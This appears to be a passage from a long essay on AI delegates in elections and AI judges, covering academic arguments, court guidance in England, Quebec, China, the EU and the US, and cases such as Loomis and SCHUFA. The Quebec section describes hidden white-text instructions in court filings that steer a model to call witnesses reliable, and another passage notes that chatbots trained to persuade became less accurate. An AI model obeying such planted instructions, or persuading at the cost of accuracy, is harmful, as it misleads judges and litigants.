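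César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective decisions, has suggested giving every citizen an AI delegate that would learn their views and vote on laws for them. Few people have time to read hundreds of bills, and at present they have to choose a politician who may share their view on taxes but not on housing. A delegate could treat each issue separately. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of this idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Language models predicted people's preferences better than the simple assumption that everyone supports whatever their preferred candidate proposes.

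An AI delegate that beats that rule may still be too inaccurate to vote on its owner's behalf. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill and 48% oppose it. If every delegate has a 75% chance of voting as its owner would, the expected vote in favour is 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25, or 51%. The bill still passes, but by a smaller margin. Now suppose the delegates are right for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, perhaps because opponents have written more about politics online. The expected vote in favour falls to 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20, or 46%, and the bill fails even though most citizens support it.

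Better models would reduce these errors, and a citizen could check how her delegate planned to vote and change that vote. But many people would want a delegate because they do not have time to check. Whoever runs the system would also have a record of everyone's political opinions, which would undermine the secret ballot.

Even a delegate that never made a wrong prediction would raise a problem that a court's verdict does not. If magistrates refuse the woman bail because they think she missed two hearings when she missed only one, a higher court can correct the mistake. Reasonable people could disagree about parts of the decision, but it is still about her, and she can demand that the magistrates justify it by the law and the facts. In principle, somebody else could examine the same case and find a better answer.

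A voter can be wrong about facts. She may believe that a party will cut hospital waiting times when its own budget makes that impossible, and a friend or a chatbot can point this out. But if she understands the budget and still cares more about lower taxes, no expert can work out for her how much she should care, because there is no correct answer. She does not have to give reasons, and she may change her mind on the way to the polling station. An AI delegate that had already voted for her based on last month's opinions would have taken away her chance to do so.

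Some theorists of democracy argue that elections have right answers, at least on questions such as which policy would reduce unemployment. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a large majority is very likely to be right. This is a good reason to give voters accurate information, which AI could help provide. But it gives little support to letting AI vote for them, because millions of AI delegates running on the same model would not judge independently.

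People already let others cast their votes. A British voter who will be abroad on election day can appoint a proxy, tell him which candidate she wants and trust him to mark the ballot paper. A machine could do the same, since she has already made the choice, but Hidalgo's AI delegate would make the choice for her.

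## Why it may matter that a human decides

A verdict, unlike a vote, can be correct or mistaken. If an AI system reached correct verdicts as often as a good judge, it is not obvious what anyone would lose by letting it decide. No one has yet shown that a system can do this across a court's work, but imagining one that could helps separate objections that depend on the system's mistakes from those that would remain without them.

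### A blind test for judges

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that we should in principle accept such a system as a judge. He wants courts to look at the quality of its opinions and ignore how it produces them. He proposes a test named after John Henry, a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average judges would write opinions on the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would read them without knowing who wrote each one. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average judge's do. It need not match the best judges, because courts cannot fill every post with them.

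Volokh proposes introducing AI judges in steps. A court might first use AI to interpret for witnesses, then to draft opinions on a judge's instructions, then to recommend results. If judges keep adopting its drafts, he would let it decide cases, much as a law firm promotes a junior lawyer whose judgement it has come to trust. The AI judge would write the best argument for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. Volokh treats fact-finding separately, and his proposal depends on engineers protecting the system against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him asking why we should prefer judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

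Measuring persuasion is risky, though. In the warehouse worker's case, an opinion that left out her conversation about the forklift could persuade any panel that had not read the file. Chatbots have already out-persuaded expert debaters, and training them to persuade has tended to make their claims less accurate. Volokh points out that panel members who find an argument persuasive have concluded that its result is correct. But they can be wrong, and a system that improves faster at persuading than at judging will mislead them more often. Testing the system on ten ordinary cases would also provide little evidence of how it treats a tenant who missed a deadline because he was in a coma.

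A better test could deal with much of this by giving the panel the full file and including unusual cases. It is harder to say whether people should still object to a system that passed such a test.

### Whether the reasons are real

Posner objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he also spoke of a "paradox of the official story", the gap between how judges publicly justify their decisions and how they make them. Models learn from the public justifications.

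This is awkward for human judges too. If the official story describes how judges ought to decide, a model may follow it more faithfully than they do. But if judges are right to consider more than the official story, their published opinions have been leaving out some of what they considered. Coan and Surden (2024) note in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that judges' true motives are often unclear even to the judges themselves. Similarly, the lawyers whose sentences were influenced by a throw of the dice mostly thought that the dice had not mattered.

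In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that a difference would remain even if a machine's rulings matched a judge's word for word. He imagines a "syntax monster" that knows the statistical patterns in everything people have written. From the parties' documents, it predicts exactly what a human judge would have written: Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can explain only that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. A judge might answer that Tom had promised to pay, which is at least an attempt to justify the order, even if the reason is a bad one. Nothing would be missing if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, because she also relies on correlations.

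Yet the monster copies every word, so its ruling would include the judge's reasons. Tom could read that he has to pay because of his promise, and a higher court could check whether that is a good reason. He could not assume that the promise affected the result, but people could test this by deleting the promise from the file and running the system again to see whether Tom still loses. They could do the same with his surname and address. Nobody can rerun a human judge like this, because she remembers the case. If the ruling changed when the promise was removed but not when irrelevant details were, Tom would have better evidence of why he lost than most litigants get.

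Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that this is just another correlation. The disagreement is then about whether a decision-maker has to grasp a reason or only has to follow it reliably. Following it reliably could be enough for someone who mainly wants protection from arbitrary rulings, but not for someone who thinks the state owes Tom a justification from a person who believes it.

### Judges who could be judged

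Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who sends someone to prison knows that she could one day be on trial herself, which makes the verdict a form of self-rule. By this standard, however an AI reasons, it should not judge people unless it could also be put on trial.

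In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this is a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become better by every measure of results. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

The argument fits juries best and many judges less well. An American immigration judge is a US citizen, so she will never seek asylum in her own court. If her decisions are legitimate anyway, judges need not be subject to the same judgement they pass on others. Perhaps it is enough that she lives under the same legal system and could face some other court, but that is a much weaker bond with the applicant in front of her.

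In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further purposes, which a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One purpose could be to give those in charge a motive to keep the law tolerable. Legislators who set up an AI court would have that motive if the court could also try them and their children.

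A machine could shorten prison sentences, and a prisoner released six months early gains the same six months whether a machine or a person made the decision. But it may be impossible for a machine to show him mercy out of fellow feeling. How much this matters probably depends on whether mercy is valuable for its effect on the prisoner or for what it expresses about the people punishing him.

### Someone to answer for the decision

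*Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes a woman who goes to court to contest a fine she thinks is a mistake. A machine could process her statement and return the right answer. But a hearing is also supposed to give her somebody who will listen, explain how they weighed her arguments and take responsibility for the result.

Judges face limited personal consequences for their mistakes. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and the usual consequence of an error is that a higher court reverses it, which it could also do to a machine's ruling. But people can criticise a judge by name, discipline her for misconduct and, in many American states, vote her out, and these sanctions would mean nothing to a machine.

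A government could instead make an official responsible for the system, as Albania did when it put its prime minister in charge of Diella. This gives people someone to blame when the whole system fails, but it is less useful to the woman with the fine. Ministers and officials were responsible for Robodebt, but none of them had looked at a student's payslips and concluded that she owed the money. She could complain about the scheme, but she could not challenge anyone's reasoning about her case because nobody had considered it.

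Requiring a human signature does not guarantee that a human made the decision. An official who signs 300 machine rulings a day takes the blame for decisions she had no time to make. Avery cites experimental work in which people tended to defer to AI in morally difficult decisions and took less personal responsibility as a result. The argument from responsibility therefore supports having a human make the decision, but gives little support to requiring only a signature.

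Posner connects responsibility with close calls, where he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". People could argue about a machine's ruling too, but a judge can reply, change her mind in the next case or lose her reputation. Keeping a human also does little harm in close calls, because a more accurate decision-maker has little to add when the arguments on each side are almost equally good. A less reliable human would do more harm in cases with a clear answer. However, it is hard to know which cases are close, which is a problem for any plan that divides cases in this way.

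### Polls, coins and the meaning of words

Some American judges have proposed a smaller role for language models, as evidence of what words ordinarily mean. This appeals to textualists, who interpret a law according to what a reasonable reader would have understood it to mean when it was written. In a 2024 robbery case, *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him, which would increase the robber's sentence. Judge Kevin Newsom asked three models several times each what the phrase ordinarily means. In their answers, it consistently required tangible force. This agreed with the dictionaries and his own intuition, and he concluded that the increase should not have applied.

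In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that models cannot make such decisions objective. One problem is that there is nothing to check a model's answer against. Textualists themselves describe the ordinary reader as hypothetical, and who counts as a "reasonable" reader depends partly on values. To test whether a model understood "vehicle" as people do, other researchers tried different prompts until its answers resembled those in a survey of real people. Pruss and Allen object that this recreates a result the researchers had already chosen as correct.

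Pruss and Allen's more basic objection would apply even to a model that predicted public opinion perfectly. During a Supreme Court hearing in December 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts wondered whether polling 100 ordinary speakers of English might be the most useful way to settle what a law means. Pruss and Allen reply that a judge who let a poll decide a case would remove her own bias from the result, but so would a judge who flipped a coin, and both would have failed in their duty to decide.

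That duty comes, as they say, from the US Constitution and American legal culture, so its existence alone doesn't show that people should never change it. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require constitutional amendments. Letting ordinary people decide can also be legitimate, as it is with juries. A better objection to the poll is that its respondents have not heard the case. Jurors listen to both sides and argue with one another before deciding what was reasonable, whereas a poll, or a model's imitation of one, involves neither step.

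Pruss and Allen would let judges treat a model's answer as one flawed piece of evidence, like a dictionary definition, but never ask it whether someone broke the law. The distinction is sensible, but the two uses can be nearly the same in practice. Newsom accepted the models' definition, which required tangible force. Pointing a gun involves none, so he had little left to decide.

### Where the judgement goes

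Coan and Surden's central claim, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment", is that a court using AI to avoid a moral or political choice only moves that choice elsewhere, perhaps into the selection of the model or the wording of the question. They asked two models whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes, would stop a state governor from moving into someone's house. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes, reading the amendment as protection from officials in general. Both readings are defensible, so a judge who consults only one model gets one of them without seeing that there was a choice.

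In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden also gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two recent Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. With no instructions about method, both models followed the older precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They did the same when told to decide as liberals who think the Constitution's meaning develops over time. When told to follow the Constitution's original meaning, both models overruled the precedents.

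The models also reversed their decisions in every case when given counterarguments that a first-year law student could have thought of. Both models are now old, and Suttle and Lillis found that some newer ones hold to their decisions much better. But somebody would still have to tell even a steadier model whether to follow original meaning, or leave that choice to its training.

Coan and Surden do not conclude that courts should avoid AI, and they describe the comparison with physics as rough. Moving a judgement from judges to the people who write an AI system's instructions can improve it. Suppose a system that decides eviction cases is told to resolve doubts in favour of the tenant. If Parliament had debated and passed that rule, it would be ordinary legislation, and arguably better than leaving the matter to each judge's temperament. If a contractor had typed it into the system's settings,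 it would affect just as many families without anyone having voted for it or even knowing about it. The claim is therefore a reason to ask who writes the instructions and whether the public can see them.

### What people accept

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, a 2019 article in the Stanford Technology Law Review, predicts that AI adjudication will tend to make the legal system more incomprehensible, alienating and disillusioning. Experiments have tested part of this prediction by asking people how they react to AI judges.

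*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand, and in some circumstances people considered the AI court no less fair. The human advantage seemed to come mainly from beliefs about accuracy and about how thoroughly the judge had considered the case, and less from doubts about whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective. If so, much of the gap could disappear once people had good evidence that a system was accurate and thorough.

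Avery's experiments point to a problem that accuracy might not solve. Participants read about a court ruling on the use of a public park. The ruling's text was always the same, but in different versions the court had worked without AI, used AI only for research, or approved a ruling that AI had researched and drafted. When AI had done both the research and the drafting, participants thought the ruling had less moral authority, was less able to influence moral beliefs, and was less connected to what society considers acceptable. Using AI only for research had a similar but smaller effect, and a parallel experiment on legislation showed the same pattern.

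Avery reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and acknowledges that the samples were modest. A statistically significant drop could still be too small to change whether anyone obeys a court. The participants were also judging a stranger's dispute. Someone who had waited two years for a ruling on her own home might care either less or much more about who drafted it.

Avery suggests that the public's response may be part of what makes something law. He compares law without that recognition to an apple that looks perfect but that nobody recognises as food. The comparison makes legitimacy depend too heavily on attitudes that could be mistaken. If researchers had run the same experiment in 1900 and varied whether the judge was a man or a woman, many participants would probably have given the woman's ruling less authority. Their prejudice would have been no reason to doubt her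 ruling. People can also accept a court they should reject, for instance because its chatbot is friendly and they never learn that it gets deadlines wrong.

Public acceptance still matters, because courts rely on most people obeying rulings without being forced to. If a government introduced AI judges despite strong public opposition, more losing parties might refuse to pay. Hiding the AI's role would be a bad response. The rulings might keep their authority for a while, but only because people did not know how the court had made them.

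### People who get no hearing

In all these arguments, the alternative to a machine is a judge who has time for the case. Many people cannot get such a judge. They drop claims because they cannot afford a lawyer, or because any money they won would come too late to help. Volokh expects AI judges to be cheaper and quicker than human ones, and so to make courts more accessible to poor and middle-class people.

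Suppose 1,000 tenants are each owed a deposit. A human court takes three years to decide, so 400 give up. It wrongly rejects 10% of the other 600 claims, so 540 tenants get their money. An AI court decides within a week, and nobody gives up. It wrongly rejects 15% of the claims, but 850 tenants get their money. In this example, the AI court would get more tenants their money as long as it wrongly rejected fewer than 46% of claims. A human judge could have been in the tenants' position and would have signed her name to the ruling, but that means little to the 400 who would have given up before she ruled.

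The calculation leaves out the effect on landlords. A quick and cheap court would probably attract more bad claims, and each one it wrongly allowed would make a landlord pay money they did not owe. The example also treats the three-year wait as fixed, although a government could shorten it by hiring more judges. The government may have less reason to do so if AI courts make delays less embarrassing. People with large claims could then end up with human judges while everyone else gets machines. The argument from reciprocity is strongest in that situation, because the people who designed the machines would rarely be judged by them.

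A court could let people choose between a machine and a human judge. But a tenant who can have a machine decide her case next week or a judge decide it in three years is hardly choosing freely, and a landlord who is holding her money may insist on the judge because he is happy to wait.

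## Where courts and laws draw the line between aid and decision

Most courts with a policy on AI allow judges to use it as an aid but require a human to make the decision. They disagree about how much help a judge can accept before the decision is no longer really hers.

### England and Quebec

In October 2026 the senior judges of England and Wales published the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They describe their approach as "cautious but positive" and want AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Under a stricter passage quoted by the legal news site Legal Cheek, AI tools must not decide the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". The responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

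The word "displace" is open to interpretation. In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, became the first judge in England known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, so the tool displaced none of his reasoning. A judge who did not know the answer could approve the same paragraph after checking every sentence, and a reader could not tell from the judgment whether the judge had known the answer beforehand.

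The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises individual judges. It suggests using AI to summarise long texts and do administrative work, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

Quebec's courts are stricter. *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 31 August 2026) advises judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse the facts, assess evidence or draft any of the reasons for a decision. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that the courts felt more urgency after a newspaper found a Quebec decision that cited nonexistent cases.

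A Quebec judge may still use AI to search a particular document, or to build a chronology from facts she has already identified. In the warehouse worker's case, the judge would therefore have to notice the conversation about the forklift before the tool produced its timeline. She may also ask for a "strictly descriptive" summary. Under the guidelines, a tool may select material to report what someone said or wrote, but the judge must decide what is relevant or credible.

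That distinction is hard to apply to a summary, because cutting 600 pages to two requires judging what is relevant. A judge could get closer to pure description by asking for a list of every passage that mentions the forklift, with page numbers, and reading those passages herself.

The guidelines also advise judges not to give AI tools draft judgments or notes on current cases, to protect confidentiality and the secrecy of deliberations. They warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions. For example, a company could use white text on a white page to instruct a model to describe the company's witnesses as reliable. A judge who follows all this advice will have few uses for AI in a live case.

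The guidelines' binding force is less clear. They state that AI "must not" determine an outcome, but they are described in the same text as recommendations and contain no penalty. The chief justices say in the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec press release *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) that generative AI cannot do even part of the work of judging.

A South African case about the repossession of a Mercedes shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The borrower claimed that his bank had not credited some of his payments. According to ITWeb, the judge asked ChatGPT to compare his payments with the bank's ledger and disclosed this in the judgment. After checking the result, the judge wrote that it was accurate. The court found that the bank had credited the payments, and the borrower had to return the car.

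Quebec's guidelines would advise against this use, because the comparison helped settle a disputed fact. Another South African judge, Ingrid Opperman, draws the line where AI stops assisting the judge and becomes a "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". The Mercedes case seems to fall on the permitted side. Her test fits this task better, since anyone with the ledger can check the arithmetic. Her test would have given less protection if the judge had asked ChatGPT whether the borrower was lying.

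### China's broader idea of assistance

A December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts from China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from replacing judges however far the technology advances, treats AI results only as a reference, and keeps responsibility with the judges. Users may also refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Yet the opinion encourages courts to use AI for much of the work that Quebec reserves for judges. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Chinese software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, and local projects that offer "robojudges".

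The table compares the Chinese opinion with the English and Quebec texts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) is one account of the English pilots.

| Task for AI | Quebec | England and Wales | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Advised against until the courts have evaluated a tool | In pilots | Encouraged |
| Legal research | Only within documents the judge supplies | Advised against | Encouraged |
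| Drafting the reasons for a judgment | Advised against | Not if it displaces the judge's reasoning | Encouraged as assistance |
| Suggesting a sentence | Advised against | Not if it determines the outcome | Encouraged as assistance |
| Deciding the case | No | No | No |

All three reject AI judges, but a Chinese judge can receive the relevant cases, a suggested sentence and a draft judgment from software and still count as the person who decided.

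The Chinese opinion also encourages systems that warn when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. Such a warning could reduce noise, and the judge remains free to ignore it. But if her superiors can see the warning, she may have to defend a lenient sentence when a colleague who follows the average would not. This could discourage equity, because justified exceptions to a rule often look unusual.

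Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, similarly fears a drift from standardised summaries and risk scores to "standardised dispositions", as reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. A rule against AI judges would not stop this, because a human would still sign every decision.

### The European Union's categories

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its developer intends it to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The same category covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The Act's preamble says the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". It also excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, from the high-risk category.

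A high-risk system is allowed, but its developer must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

The Act makes an exception for some systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, as long as they do not significantly influence the decision. The developer first decides whether its system qualifies and must document why. A company could therefore classify its summarising tool as preparatory, even though a summary that omitted the forklift conversation could change who wins. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them or predict things about them.

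For elections, the high-risk category covers systems intended to influence the result or how people vote. It excludes tools that voters are not directly exposed to, such as software that plans a campaign's leaflet deliveries. A party's chatbot built to win over undecided voters would probably be covered. A general chatbot is less clearly covered, even if it repeatedly recommends the same two parties, because its developer may not intend it to influence votes. The category does not seem to cover software for checking voter rolls, even though such software can affect an election by stopping eligible people from voting.

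These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover some uses of emotion recognition, as well as predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Ferrari and colleagues report that Brazil's courts have a similar ban on predicting reoffending from personality traits.

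### American guidance

The United States has no equivalent law for its courts. In July 2025 the federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance that lets judges use AI but cautions them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. The guidance also encourages individual courts to write their own policies. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), guidelines for judges and their staff, similarly starts from the principle that only judicial officers hold judicial authority.

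*Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025), from the National Center for State Courts, offers state courts a more detailed model. It classifies risk prediction in bail and sentencing as high-risk and requires "meaningful human review, revision, and ultimate decision-making". It rules out AI that automates decisions about incarceration, family relations, health or housing. Under these principles, a court could show a judge a risk score but could not let software decide an eviction.

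Binding federal rules look further away. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's work on AI rules has stalled over the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI, and that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Even if adopted, the draft rule would not settle whether a judge may ask a model for a draft ruling, because it covers only evidence that the parties bring to court.

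### When a score becomes a decision

Two rulings, one American and one European, deal with the point at which advice becomes a decision.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned this rating when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he could not check his score. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him.

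In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use COMPAS risk scores. A judge may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report containing the score must warn about its limits, including the secrecy of the method and concerns about how it rates minority offenders.

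Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that courts may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction depends on what happens in the judge's mind. Loomis's judge later said he would have given the same sentence without the score. That may be true, but most of the lawyers who threw dice before choosing a sentence also thought the number had not mattered. An appeal court can check whether the written reasons would justify the sentence without the score, but it cannot easily find out whether the judge would have arrived at the same sentence without seeing it.

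The European case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

EU data protection law gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. This right would have been of little use to the woman if only the lender had counted as making a decision, because the lender might not have known how SCHUFA calculated her score. SCHUFA could explain the score, but would not have counted as making a decision.

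The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, when it held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court handling the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan. When lenders rely on a score this way, calculating it is lawful only under one of the exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards.

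The test in *Loomis* is mainly whether the judge's reasons are sufficient without the score, while the SCHUFA ruling depends on how people usually use the score. The European test is harder to evade, because a lender cannot get around it by having an employee sign every refusal. That test does not directly apply to bail scores, since separate EU legislation governs data protection in criminal cases.

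A high rate of agreement can still mislead a court using this test, because officials often agree with a score that has not influenced them, as in Dane County. A better test would be how often the official would have decided differently without the score. An agency can measure that only if it sometimes withholds the score.

### The case against human-oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of a human check helps agencies justify using flawed systems and lets them blame the official doing the checking when something goes wrong.

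Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, wrote in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026) that he expected a judge facing 1,000 machine recommendations to end up approving them under economic and time pressure. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take her about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. If the court wanted her to finish in a day, she could not check them properly.

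Allegheny County's call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means that human checking never works. But the screeners could compare the score with the calls, whereas a judge who reads only an AI summary has nothing to compare it with.

One reply to Green is to train the people who check AI's output. Quebec's guidelines call for regular training on invented material, bias and anchoring. Training changed how judges in Pakistan used AI, but some trained judges still asked it to assess what the right decision was. Training also doesn't give judges more time to check, and Quebec's guidelines warn that full verification may cancel out the time AI saves.

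A more promising approach is for the judge to form her own view before she sees the AI's output. Quebec's guidelines include a checklist with an item on whether she has done this and kept a record of it. Laboratory evidence suggests that people who decide first are less influenced by wrong AI advice. But this step takes up most of the time the court hoped to save, and Quebec's checklist is optional.

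Disclosure can help people outside the court check what a judge has done. Sarah Smith, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, issued a standing order describing how she uses AI, according to the National Law Review. She mainly uses a research tool to find law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in rulings, and she states in the order that she never delegates decisions to AI. She already required lawyers to disclose some of their uses of AI and thought it unfair not to hold herself to the same standard.

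Lawyers can learn from her order what to expect in her court, but a losing party cannot learn from a general statement whether AI missed an important case in his dispute. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, suggests a more useful record for disputes about evidence. A judge would disclose that she had used AI and keep what she gave the system, its answer, the model's name and the checks she made. The borrower in the Mercedes case could then check whether the comparison left out a payment. Such records would have to protect confidential information, and judges might use AI less openly if every experiment could be used in an appeal.

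Agencies can also audit overrides, but counting them doesn't show whether they correct errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two officials each override 50. The first official overrides 45 wrong recommendations and five right ones, which reduces the number of errors from 100 to 60. The second picks at random and overrides about five wrong recommendations and 45 right ones, which raises it to about 140. Both have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, auditors need other people to decide a sample of the cases without seeing the recommendation or the official's answer.

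These replies allow human oversight to be combined with Green's own proposal. He wants agencies to submit evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, for public review and approval, before they use the algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system. Without such a requirement, an official may have to prove that a tool is unsafe while already using it to clear cases.

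### Exceptions by consent

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts towards letting AI decide. According to Vos, the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 that an AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes. It covers only disputes that can be resolved from documents, up to a limit that Vos gives as either $25,000 or $50,000. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then tests the reasoning and reviews the decision.

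This is not a fully automated decision, because a human reviews it. But the AI forms a view of the whole case before the human does, which Quebec's checklist tries to prevent. This process may still suit two builders who disagree about a $10,000 invoice, because arbitration depends on the parties' agreement and they may prefer a quick answer to a better one. Vos sees no reason in principle to stop competent commercial parties from choosing it, though he warns that the losing party might challenge an award on public-policy grounds.

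Vos thinks more people may accept machine decisions once these prove at least as reliable as human ones. He points out that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention, and suggests that courts might start with calculations such as damages for an injury. The eBay example only partly supports his prediction, because a buyer may accept an automated answer about a £20 lamp, where little is at stake, and still want a judge to decide whether she keeps her home.

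Courts cannot rely on consent in the same way, since defendants usually have not agreed to be there. Vos doubts that an AI could ever be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, although he acknowledges that others disagree. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), he accepted that a government might use AI to calculate a pension, but called a final court decision the citizen's last chance to challenge the result. He would let people give up a human decision only with fully informed consent and after Parliament had changed the law. The Council of Europe, whose member states are bound by the Convention, has guidelines that guarantee effective access to a human judge and require that generative AI output never be treated as binding.

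Informed consent to AI arbitration would require more than a signed contract. A tenant whose lease has an AI arbitration clause on page 19 has probably not thought about who would settle a dispute over her deposit. Asking her again once a dispute has begun would make her consent more meaningful, provided that the wait for a human judge was short enough for her to refuse AI arbitration.

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, has also suggested that courts might eventually accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree. One practical reason he gives, in the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, is the large number of claims written with AI. Vos asks whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. That appeal would protect people only if the judge could recognise a wrong answer, and Sales fears that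 judges will lose this ability if machines take over their research, analysis and writing.
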